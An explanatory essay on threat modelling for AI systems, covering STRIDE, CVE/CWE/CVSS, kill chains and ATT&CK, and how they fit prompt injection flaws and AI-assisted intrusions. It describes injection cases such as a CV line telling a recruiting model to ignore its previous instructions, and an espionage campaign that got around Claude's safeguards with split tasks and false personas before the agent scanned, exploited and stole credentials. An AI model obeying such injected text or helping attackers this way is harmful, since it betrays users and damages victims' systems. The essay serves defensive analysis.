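# Threat modelling for AI systems beyond vulnerability classes and kill chains

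## How threat models are built and what the classic categories assume

Threat modelling is the practice of working out in advance how someone could attack a system, or how it could fail, and what to do about it. It comes from computer security, where engineers ideally do it while a product is still being designed, because a design flaw costs far more to fix once other software depends on it. The resulting threat model is a structured account of what needs protecting, what could go wrong, what the team will do about it and whether that is enough. To build one, practitioners use shared lists of threat types, numbered records of known flaws, severity scores, and descriptions of how intruders proceed. The best-known of these aids first appeared between 1999 and 2015 and were designed for conventional software. Security teams now also apply them to systems that run on large language models, which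 came later. These systems learn their behaviour from text and also take instructions as text.

### Four questions and an office assistant

Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, reduced the practice to four questions and refined their wording from 2006 to 2014. According to *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024), a team should ask what it is building, what could go wrong with it, how to respond to those problems, and whether the team has done a good job. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, softens the last question to "a good enough job". The questions are deliberately plain so that executives and engineers can both answer them without knowing the jargon.

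A company might give its staff an assistant that reads their incoming email, searches the company's documents and can send messages on their behalf. This assistant is an AI agent, a system in which a model chooses actions and carries them out with tools over several steps. An employee might ask it to go through the morning's mail, look up the contract a customer mentions, and reply.

To answer the first question, the team draws the assistant and everything it interacts with. For the second, they might write down that a stranger's email could trick the assistant into forwarding the contract, and that the assistant could send the contract to the wrong customer with no stranger involved. For the third, Shostack takes four options from ordinary risk management. The team could mitigate the risk by requiring an employee's approval before any message leaves the company, eliminate it by removing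 the assistant's ability to send, accept the occasional misdirected reply, or transfer the risk by buying insurance. For the fourth, Shostack suggests checking over time whether penetration tests and incident reports turn up fewer or milder problems, and whether the people who did the exercise would do it again.

Newer threat modelling aids for AI fit the same scheme. Infosecurity Magazine places MAESTRO, a method that divides an agent system into layers, under the first question. It places ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, and the OWASP lists of top risks under the second.

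### What the assistant is made of

Threat modellers usually draw the system as a data flow diagram. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues on Microsoft's method, describes the diagram's elements: processes (running programs), data stores (such as files and databases), data flows between them, and "interactors" (the people and outside services at the edges). Dotted lines mark trust boundaries, where trusted elements meet untrusted ones. The article's worked example is a fictional company that collects sales figures from its salespeople's laptops. In the first diagram, the figures flow into a database that nobody reads, so the designers can see that they have left someone out.

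An AI system has some parts that such a diagram would not traditionally show. The *training data* is the material the model learned from, and the *weights* are the numbers that training produced. The weights and the program that runs them together determine how the model responds. The *context* is everything the model is given when it produces an output, including the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request, the emails, and the results of earlier steps. A *retrieval source* is a collection the system searches for material to add to the context, in this case the company's documents. *Memory* is what the system stores from one session and brings back in another. *Tools* are the functions the model can call, such as the one that sends a message, and *permissions* determine what those tools may access, for example whether the search covers one employee's folders or the whole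 firm's.

In its guidance on threat modelling for AI, Microsoft treats context assembly as a security boundary. It advises teams to trace which outside sources feed the context, what trust assumptions apply to them, and where the system actually enforces human approval.

### Instructions and data in one stream

That boundary matters because of how a language model takes in text. In the notation of *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), the developer writes a prompt $p$, the program attaches the outside data $d$, and the model computes $F(p \,\|\, d)$, where the double bar means joining two strings end to end.

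The model then processes the joined text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers, its embedding. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) points out that one function does this for the whole text. The word "send" therefore gets the same embedding in the developer's instructions as in a stranger's email, with no tag to record its source. Next, in a step called attention, the model combines information from different positions by adding up weighted contributions, so it decides whether to call the send tool from an internal state that sums trusted and untrusted parts. Developers can insert markers ("the email begins here"), which help somewhat, but an attacker can type the same markers.

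Prompt injection exploits this by placing text or other content where a model will read it, so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which a malicious user types the instruction into the prompt, from indirect injection, in which the instruction arrives through an outside source and the user may be a victim. The office assistant is exposed to indirect injection every time it opens an email. David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiting system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

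Mixing data with commands is an old problem. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how callers could manipulate the telephone network by whistling, until a redesign in the 1980s moved the control signals to a separate channel. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. A parameterised query prevents this by keeping the database from treating the input as a command. David C warns against expecting an equivalent fix for language models, because a model only predicts the next token and has no separate category of "instruction" to protect.

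Pant and colleagues try to prove that no equivalent can exist inside the model. Suppose an ideal observer looks at one internal vector and guesses whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of vectors and 1 when the distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the observer still errs one time in twenty. For raw embeddings the overlap is certain, since both kinds of text use the same common words. For vectors deeper in the network, Pant and colleagues assume it, citing successful published attacks as support.

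The argument is that no such model can guarantee a fairly specific property, which is that two outside texts with the same meaning always lead to the same decisions about tools, refusals and memory. A model could have this property and still obey every plainly worded order in an email. The argument therefore concerns guarantees and gives no estimate of how often attacks succeed. It also doesn't cover designs in which a program outside the model decides whether a message may be sent.

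### STRIDE: six kinds of threat

The oldest of the classic aids is a memo that two Microsoft engineers circulated internally on 1 April 1999. In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) wanted product teams to find threats during design, before anyone looked for errors in the code, and offered six categories whose initials spell STRIDE. Hernan and colleagues later paired each category with the security property it violates. The examples in the right-hand column apply the scheme to the office assistant.

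| Threat | Property at stake | In the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | An email falsely claims to come from the finance director |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters a price list in the document store |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An employee denies having ordered a message, and no log settles it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A reply to one customer contains another's contract |
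| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of long emails keeps the assistant busy all day |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | An outside sender gets the assistant to open staff-only files |

The team goes through the diagram element by element. Processes face all six threats; data flows and data stores face tampering, disclosure and denial of service; interactors face spoofing and repudiation. This gives non-specialists somewhere to start. Microsoft used to ask its trainees to brainstorm, and found that they did much better with some structure. Each category also has known countermeasures, although Microsoft's 2007 post *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* says that the categories overlap a good deal, since someone who gains extra privileges, for example, can use them to tamper with data.

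### Numbered flaws: CVE, CWE and CVSS

STRIDE helps a team imagine threats to a design. Once a product is in use, people find actual flaws in it and need a common way to refer to each one. Before 1999, each security tool and database used its own names. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives every publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier, such as CVE-2014-12345. According to the program's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a record contains only the identifier, a short description and some references. Other databases hold information about risk, impact and fixes, and the identifier links their entries. Flaws that can be fixed independently generally get separate records.

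Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalogue of weaknesses, or general types of flaw. MITRE, a US research organisation that also runs the CVE list for the government, created CWE in 2006 and says it has nearly 1,000 entries. SQL injection is CWE-89, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* notes, whereas an SQL injection hole in one particular product would get a CVE number. MITRE's *New to CWE* uses the example of CWE-798, which covers passwords or keys written directly into a product's source code, where an administrator cannot change them. The entry describes the mistake, the phase of development in which it tends to occur, example code, real cases and possible remedies. MITRE's *About CWE* says the aim is for developers to remove such weaknesses before release, when doing so is cheap.

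The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10, and organisations use the score to help decide what to repair first. Under the current version, a score of 9.0 or more counts as critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, published by the US standards institute NIST, warns that the score measures severity and "is not a measure of risk". NIST's National Vulnerability Database rates only a flaw's innate characteristics, so users have to assess for themselves whether anyone is exploiting it and how much it would harm their organisation. If a vendor withholds all the details, NIST assumes the worst and assigns a 10.

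### Attacks in sequence: the kill chain and ATT&CK

A list of flaws gives a defender little idea of what an intruder will do next. Three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin took up that problem in Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin's *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011). They were dealing with well-funded groups that came back year after year, often with exploits for flaws that nobody had yet published, so patching alone would not stop them. Borrowing the term "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine, they divided an intrusion into seven stages. Against an ordinary office network it might run like this:

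1. Reconnaissance: the intruders pick targets and collect staff email addresses from conference websites.
2. Weaponization: they pack an exploit and a remote-access program into a PDF.
3. Delivery: they email the PDF to an employee.
4. Exploitation: the employee opens it, and the hidden code runs.
5. Installation: the code sets up a back door that lets the intruders return.
6. Command and control: the infected machine contacts the intruders' server, and they now have "hands on the keyboard".
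7. Actions on objectives: they collect documents and copy them out, or move on to other machines.

For each stage of an intrusion, the defender considers six kinds of action: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. At the exploitation stage, for instance, monitoring software can detect the attack and a patch can deny it. The intruders have to get through every stage, so one working defence is enough to stop them, and anything they reuse in a later attempt can help the defenders stop them again. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts from one campaign, spread over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and discover a new exploit. In March the intruders get past the earlier defences by changing their packaging and delivery, but they reuse the exploit, which a mitigation still blocks. By June the defenders have defences from weaponization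 through to command and control.

ATT&CK, which MITRE began in 2013, describes the same kind of intrusion in much finer detail. It is a technique catalogue, a list of observed attacker methods grouped by purpose. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* illustrates its levels with credential theft. The *tactic* is the attacker's reason for acting, which here is to obtain credentials. The *technique* is the method, such as dumping them from the operating system. A *sub-technique* specifies where they come from, and a *procedure* records what a real group did, down to the commands. Tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion may skip some.

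The entries in ATT&CK come mostly from public incident reports and threat intelligence, so defenders can use them as a realistic script to test whether they would notice a known group of attackers at work. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, caution against using the catalogue as a checklist. One listed behaviour, running a standard command that displays a computer's network settings, is also routine for legitimate administrators. The first public release, in 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. Version 20, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) date to 13 October 2026, has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under 15 tactics for company networks, and adds techniques that target or use AI.

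### Five working assumptions

These aids rely on some shared assumptions about what flaws and attacks are like, though not every aid relies on all of them. Their makers seldom argue for these assumptions.

The CVE rule about independently fixable flaws assumes that a flaw has a location and a patch. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which assigns CVE numbers, explicitly requires that a change to the affected product itself be able to address the issue. In 2011, Hutchins and colleagues listed the belief that every compromise stems from a "fixable flaw" among the errors of conventional incident response.

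The classic categories assume that a system's behaviour is repeatable. A tester who finds a vulnerability in conventional software can usually write down the steps for a developer, then run them again after the repair to check whether it is gone. According to Microsoft's AI guidance, traditional threat modelling developed around such deterministic software, with known code paths and predictable outputs.

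The classic categories assume that an attack is carried out by a hostile person. Kohnfelder and Garg's 1999 memo defines an attack as the action of "a malicious intruder", and Strom and colleagues say that ATT&CK focuses on external adversaries. The memo describes threats more broadly, as "malicious or otherwise", and mentions administrators who accidentally do damage while browsing the web. But it puts that case in a closing section, after the six categories, among problems that software alone cannot solve.

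The classic categories assume that attacks proceed in distinct stages and at a human pace. In the kill chain, intruders reach their objectives only after six earlier phases, and Hutchins and colleagues note that the malware used in these intrusions especially needs someone to operate it by hand. Defenders have time between attempts to study the last one. ATT&CK drops the fixed order but still sorts behaviour into separate steps, each with its own purpose.

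*The classic categories assume that damage stays near the point of entry.* Analysts apply STRIDE to one component at a time, and Hernan and colleagues advise against getting too caught up in tracing follow-on consequences, though they admit that threats often appear only when separate systems are joined. The kill chain allows for movement to other machines in its last stage, and Sophos explains that the newest version of CVSS scores the effect on "subsequent" systems separately from the effect on the vulnerable one. Shostack defends the narrow view on practical grounds, arguing that a team that defines the system more broadly has less influence over its parts and can act on a smaller share of its findings.

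## Vulnerability records: how well weakness classes describe AI flaws

Security databases now hold a good number of flaws in software built around language models, so we can check how well the classic weakness classes fit them. The people filing these flaws mostly have no trouble finding a label, which suggests the fit is not bad. The typical record describes a kind of programming mistake that is older than language models. It is less clear that the label tells a defender enough about the attack.

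### Old mistakes in new software

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026. These are public notices that warn users of an open-source package about a flaw in it. Because the researchers searched for words such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", 35 of the advisories concern packages whose purpose is unrelated to language models.

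The advisories carry 99 different CWE labels. The most common is code injection (CWE-94), in which a program builds code out of outside text and runs it, with 24 occurrences. Command injection (CWE-77), in which a program does the same with commands, appears 22 times, and a narrower label for operating-system commands (CWE-78) appears 19 times. Unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502), which appears 22 times, means carelessly turning a stored file back into a working object, which lets a malicious file run code as it loads.

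Shifat and colleagues found no evidence of a new class of coding mistake specific to language models. Their method was very unlikely to find one, because advisory writers choose labels from the existing catalogue. The count does show, however, that the existing labels were usable.

Many of these flaws don't involve a model's behaviour. One record describes a flaw in Transformers, a widely used library for running models, that let a crafted model file execute an attacker's code when loaded, without the model producing any output. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such cases from those in which the attack has to pass through a model. They took 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a site that pays for reports of flaws in AI software, and gathered 2,888 distinct records about them from three databases.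 Five security researchers then reconstructed how each attack worked.

Only 116 of the screened records substantively concerned language-model systems. The model was a necessary part of the attack in 41 of them, which is about a third of the relevant records but only 1.4% of all records screened. The count of 41 is cautious because it excludes cases with too little evidence.

Of the 41, 65.9% fall into four classes: code injection, SQL injection, command injection and the general injection class, CWE-74. Path traversal and cross-site scripting, which are common in ordinary software, matter much less here. Ma and colleagues thought the CWE labels did not show how the model was involved, so they added their own taxonomy based on what the software does with the model's output. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

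| What happens to the model's output | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs it as code or as a formula | 20 | A spreadsheet helper evaluates a formula the model wrote |
| The program runs it as a database query | 7 | The model turns a question into SQL, and the SQL deletes a table |
| It selects a tool or fills in the tool's arguments | 7 | The model gives a file-reading tool the path of a private file |
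| The program displays it as a web page or formatted text | 4 | A reply contains a script that runs in the reader's browser |
| Another program parses it or passes it on | 3 | A malformed tool call makes the parser execute code |

A flaw in Langroid, a framework for building agents, belongs in the first row. An attacker could get the agent to write a malicious expression into one field of a query plan. The program then evaluated that expression, which could give the attacker control of the machine.

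### Familiar fixes

The best argument for keeping the classic classes is that they lead to repairs. In the Langroid case a developer doesn't need to know how the attacker persuaded the model. It is enough to stop evaluating whatever the model writes, or to permit only a short list of harmless operations, and this works against every possible wording of the attack. About four in five of the advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected already had a fix at the time. Ma and colleagues could identify a patched version for each of their 41 cases. (Both figures probably flatter the situation, as maintainers often publish a flaw only once they have a patch.)

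MITRE similarly observes, in a note in *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities ultimately result from weaknesses found in most kinds of software. CWE even lists "excessive agency", a newer concern in which a model has more power than its task needs, as another name for an old class, CWE-250 (execution with unnecessary privileges).

There is some evidence that flaws running through a model are harder to repair. Ma and colleagues gave theirs to 20 combinations of automated repair agents and models, including GPT-5.2-Codex, which newer models have since replaced. The success rate was on average 10.8% lower than for conventional flaws, and 16 of the 20 combinations repaired nothing in at least one category. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. This is plausible because a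 patch has to preserve what the software is for. For example, a product that answers questions by running model-written queries must keep running them after the patch, so the repair has to separate good queries from bad ones. However, the experiment tested only AI repair tools, and human maintainers had already fixed the same flaws.

### The steps before the last one

In one of the GitHub advisories, an attacker's text enters a prompt, the model copies it into the arguments of a tool call, and the program passes those arguments unchecked to a function that executes commands. "Command injection" describes the end of this sequence. GitHub advisories have no structured field for the model's role, so a defender has to read the full description to learn whether a stranger's email could trigger the attack.

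To recover the earlier steps, Shifat and colleagues drew a random sample of 100 advisories and labelled them by hand with the 2025 edition of OWASP's top ten risks for language-model applications. Supply chain problems came first with 44, followed by excessive agency with 20 and prompt injection with 18. The first figure says little about models, since every advisory concerns a package that other people build on and the category is very broad. The combinations are more informative. Thirty-seven advisories needed more than one label, and seven combined prompt injection, careless handling of the model's output and excessive agency, which is the sequence just described. (OWASP has since issued a 2026 edition. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is still first, and excessive agency is now third, up from sixth.)

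The eighteen prompt injection cases were spread across CWE classes. Five were labelled as command injection and four as cross-site scripting. CWE has an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, but it is not in the list of pairings that occurred at least four times, so a company searching by that label would have missed most of the eighteen.

Some attacks succeed without exploiting a coding mistake. Suppose a stranger uses an email to get the office assistant to forward a customer's contract. The search tool returns a document that the employee is allowed to read, and the mail tool sends it to a valid address. No program runs outside text as a command, so a patch that screens for dangerous commands would not stop the attack. The weakness class for unnecessary privileges also fits poorly, because an assistant that handles correspondence needs to read documents and send mail.

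### The SQL injection analogy

CWE groups prompt injection with the older injection flaws. *CWE 1427*, a copy of the entry kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists it as a child of command injection. People usually compare it with SQL injection, which also exploits a mixture of commands and data.

Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by name and builds its database query by joining strings:

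`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '` + input + `'`

A visitor types `x' OR '1'='1` as a name. The first quotation mark closes the name early, and the database treats the rest as a second condition. Because 1 always equals 1, the database returns every customer.

The parameterised version is `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?`. The database works out the structure of the query from this text alone. The visitor's input arrives separately, as a value to compare with the names, so if an attacker types `x' OR '1'='1`, the database looks for a customer with that name. The developer doesn't have to guess what attackers will type, because no input can change the query's structure.

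A language model has no such step, since it takes in the instructions and the email as one stream. The assistant also can't treat the email as inert, as a database can treat a name, because the email has to be able to influence the result for the assistant to be useful. When an honest customer writes "Please send me the contract by Friday", the employee may well want the assistant to act on the request.

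For this reason David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. He doubts that any of the main lines of research will stop the attack completely, whether detecting injected text, training models to prioritise the developer's instructions, or marking which parts are data. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is weaker still, because an attacker can reword them endlessly.

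He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Designers should assume that the trick will sometimes work and use ordinary software to limit what follows. He favours a rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then lose access to the contracts. This safeguard holds whatever the email says, but unlike a parameterised query, it removes a useful function, because the assistant can no longer look up the contract a new customer is asking about.

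MITRE notes that the distinction between control and data is "not necessarily as deep" from the catalogue's point of view, because CWE classifies insecure behaviour whether the cause lies in code, configuration or learned data. This approach is reasonable for a catalogue but a poor guide to repair, since the parent class, command injection, calls for neutralising "special elements" in the input, and English has no finite set of those.

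The two problems also occur in the same product. In seven of Ma and colleagues' cases, the model's output became a database query. Parameters protect a query whose structure the developer wrote, so they may not help if the model writes the whole query. The developer then has to rely on other limits, such as a database account that can read only certain tables.

People don't always use a reliable fix. David C writes that SQL injection is nearly 30 years old, that attacks peaked around 2010, and that it is now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. The SQL injection label still appears 11 times in the advisories Shifat and colleagues collected.

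### What vendors decline to call a vulnerability

A flaw gets into these databases only if someone reports it and someone else accepts it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors as of August 2025 and found no channel for reporting flaws at 96 of them. Only 48 mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The table shows how many times those policies put a problem in or out of scope.

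| Problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Bypassing authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors readily accept a problem that they can describe as a breach of an ordinary security goal, such as keeping one customer's data from another. They are more reluctant to accept complaints about what the model says. Their reasons resemble the assumptions built into the classic vulnerability classes. Five vendors excluded problems that testers could not reproduce; Meta's wording is "cannot consistently be reproduced". Two said they could not patch such problems. OpenAI says in its policy that model safety issues are not standalone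 flaws that it can fix directly. Seven vendors regarded the behaviour as expected, and eight wanted proof of a security impact. Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and that full mitigation may be infeasible.

Some of these refusals are sensible. A chatbot that gets a date wrong has not suffered a security breach, and a bounty programme that paid for every such error would soon get more reports than it could handle. Vendors may still look at problems that their bounties don't cover. Eight vendors, including OpenAI, direct AI issues to a separate, unpaid channel. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, didn't mention AI in its policy but still patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code.

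But as a result, flaw records contain very little about some common kinds of harm. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with about 320 public incidents involving the same vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The true gap may be smaller, because the incidents come largely from news coverage, which covers conspicuous failures more than quiet break-ins.

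Vendors' views also influence the CVE list, because many of the organisations that assign CVE numbers are vendors numbering flaws in their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organisation with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor, should get the first opportunity to assign a number. NVIDIA has argued that CVE numbers should generally go to applications and frameworks, not models. It regards a model's tendency to memorise data or fail on adversarial inputs as a statistical property that application developers have to design around.

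### Changes to the rules

The CVE rules in force since 25 August 2026 can cover AI flaws. They define a vulnerability to include "conditions or behaviors" that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an implicit one, which would include the stolen contract. But under another rule, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, which would seem to rule out most ways of getting an injection past a filter. Assigners are also still asked to consider whether flaws are independently fixable.

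More specific guidance has been slow to arrive. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record that a working group was drafting the programme's position on AI in January 2025, and that by October it had a draft playbook on when problems such as prompt injection should get a CVE number. Members were still discussing whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post. The group thought that most issues arise in applications rather than in the models themselves. A separate plan, the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, would let AI companies assign numbers to flaws that they use AI to find in other suppliers' products, without changing the existing rules.

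Meanwhile, the growing volume of ordinary reports has reduced the information attached to each record. CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and on 15 April 2026 NIST gave up its goal of fully analysing every one, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026). More records will presumably now carry only the labels their filers chose.

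CVSS 4.0, published in 2023, has no measure for a model's part in an attack. An assessor scoring a prompt injection that succeeds one time in ten has to use general ratings such as attack complexity.

CWE has changed the most. In April 2026 MITRE grouped 17 of its 944 weaknesses into a view for AI products. Thirteen are general. The other four, which were also already in the catalogue, are specific to AI: prompt injection, failure to check a generative model's output, badly chosen model settings, and recognition systems that can be fooled by altered inputs. Version 5.0, dated 28 October in MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), adds AI-specific development phases, so mistakes and remedies can be recorded against stages that ordinary software projects don't have.

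A record can therefore now show the model's part in a flaw, if the filer chooses to include it. In November 2026 CIRCL listed a flaw in Kiro Web, an Amazon coding service, under both operating-system command injection and prompt injection. An outsider could run commands in a subscriber's development environment by planting content that the agent would repeat back to the user. The attack worked when the agent was running certain models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3-coder-next. Conventional records identify the affected versions of a product, but a Kiro subscriber's exposure also depended on the model.

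## Attack records: what kill chains and technique catalogues capture

A flaw record describes a way into a system, whether or not anyone has used it. Learning what attackers do with AI requires studying actual attacks, and the company whose model they used is well placed to do that. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned from its model Claude for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They described each account's activity using ATT&CK, MITRE's technique catalogue. Every action they coded fitted somewhere in the catalogue, but they concluded that the catalogue doesn't capture what makes the most dangerous attackers dangerous.

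### What the banned accounts asked for

Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators identified the accounts. The team then summarised each account's activity, picked out the techniques in the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics of that version.

| What people used Claude for | Share of accounts |
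|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or evading security software | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement (going from one machine to others inside a network) | 6.5% |

These counts cover only the steps for which people used Claude. Someone who wrote malware with Claude and then broke into a company without it would appear only as a malware writer. This may be why some common parts of real intrusions, such as attacks on cloud infrastructure, are rare in the data. Guru and colleagues also selected, from the accounts Anthropic had banned, only those they had enough detail about, so the percentages don't describe malicious users in general.

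Between the first and second halves of the year, the use of Claude to find user accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%, and its use for automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Its use for phishing fell by 8.6%, and its use for developing malware and other tools fell by 12%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, presents this as a shift from gaining entry to acting inside networks. The shift is small. The most common techniques barely changed, and the median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves.

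### A risk score that adds

The team also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

$$\text{risk} = T + V + I, \qquad T \le 35,\quad V \le 35,\quad I \le 30$$

$T$, for threat, covers how clear the person's malicious intent is, how skilled they are and how hard they try to avoid detection. Claude grades the skill from the person's prompts and use of tools. $V$, for vulnerability, covers how much the model could contribute to the harm and how risky the interface is, with programming interfaces and coding agents scoring highest. $I$, for impact, covers actual or potential consequences.

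Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero anywhere makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues avoid this by adding instead. They imagine a beginner who is experimenting with a coding agent and accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. Because the beginner has no malicious intent, multiplying would give a score of zero, while adding still draws attention to the case. The drawback is that the sum measures how concerning a case is but doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

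The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27), explaining about 7% of the variation. Skill was only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.28 with the other parts of the score. The least skilled people used Claude for about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled for about 20, so the number of techniques is no longer a good indicator of expertise. The strongest marker of a high score was lateral movement. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

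Some of that difference may come from how the score works. A person moving around inside a company's network has a victim, and so probably earns points for impact. Guru and colleagues checked for a similar problem with technical skill by removing it from the score, and the ranking of accounts hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order). They describe no such check for impact.

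### An espionage campaign run through a coding agent

Guru and colleagues mainly conclude that the way attackers organise the AI matters more than which techniques they use. They base this largely on one campaign, which MITRE ATT&CK dates to September 2025 and attributes to GTG-1002, an espionage group with likely links to China. Anthropic reported the campaign publicly that November. It targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government.

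The group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to open-source penetration testing tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for giving models access to tools. To get around Claude's safeguards, the operators split the attack into small tasks and set up false personas.

Claude scanned the targets' internet-facing services and exploited a flaw in a public web server. Once inside, it found databases and administrators' pages, collected keys and other credentials, and used them to move through the victim's cloud systems. Guru and colleagues stress that it chose what to probe next without waiting for an operator, and adapted to systems that nobody had anticipated. It then prepared tens of thousands of internal records for removal.

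People still set the strategy and directed the final extraction of data. The AI Incident Database's *Chinese State-Sponsored GTG-1002 Leverages Claude AI and MCP for Cyberespionage* (2025) puts the AI's share of the work at 80–90%, with humans selecting the targets and overseeing key points of escalation.

GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, although the campaign looks unremarkable in ATT&CK terms. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts used, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. They attribute the score to the campaign's scaffolding, the code and tools built around a model, which let Claude chain the steps together by itself.

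The score doesn't establish that reading of the case, though it is plausible. An account can reach 100 only with full marks for threat, vulnerability and impact, so GTG-1002 would stand out for its intent and its victims as well as its scaffolding. The study also doesn't measure orchestration separately, so the 832 accounts can't be compared on it. The data do support the other part of the conclusion, that counting techniques is a bad way to find the most dangerous attackers.

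Technique counts also depend on who codes the attack. Before MITRE's October 2026 release, its entry for the campaign had 26 techniques and sub-techniques. Guru and colleagues single out three techniques, none of them among those 26, as signs of hands-on work inside the network: logging in to other machines remotely, exploiting services on them, and archiving the collected data.

Anthropic could reconstruct the campaign in such detail because GTG-1002 ran it through Claude. But a company sees only its own users, and attackers can use several models. VPN Central's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems* describes a breach of Mexican government systems in which the attackers also tried and failed to reach a water utility's control systems. The security firm Dragos examined more than 350 files from the attack, mostly scripts written by AI and logs of the attackers' exchanges with it.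 Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and wrote reports in Spanish. Anthropic's records alone would therefore show the break-in but little of what the attackers did with the data, while OpenAI's would show mainly how the data was used.

### Behaviours without an entry

Guru and colleagues name several behaviours for which ATT&CK had no entry. An AI agent may orchestrate the whole kill chain, decide in real time where to turn next, carry out actions with no human involved, or choose its own targets. (GTG-1002 is not an example of the last, since people chose its targets.)

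ATT&CK sorts an attack into separate actions, while orchestration concerns how the actions connect and who decides on the next one. An analyst can therefore code every action correctly and still fail to record the orchestration. Guru and colleagues suggest adding categories that cut across the existing ones and link several techniques. In June 2026 Anthropic was discussing such changes with MITRE.

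MITRE has released two versions of ATT&CK since the one the study used. Version 19, released on 28 April 2026, had 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques for company networks, and version 20 added a net five techniques and four sub-techniques in October. Version 19 also split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Defense Evasion was the largest category in Anthropic's data, present in 84.4% of accounts, so anyone comparing a later year with this one will have to recode those accounts.

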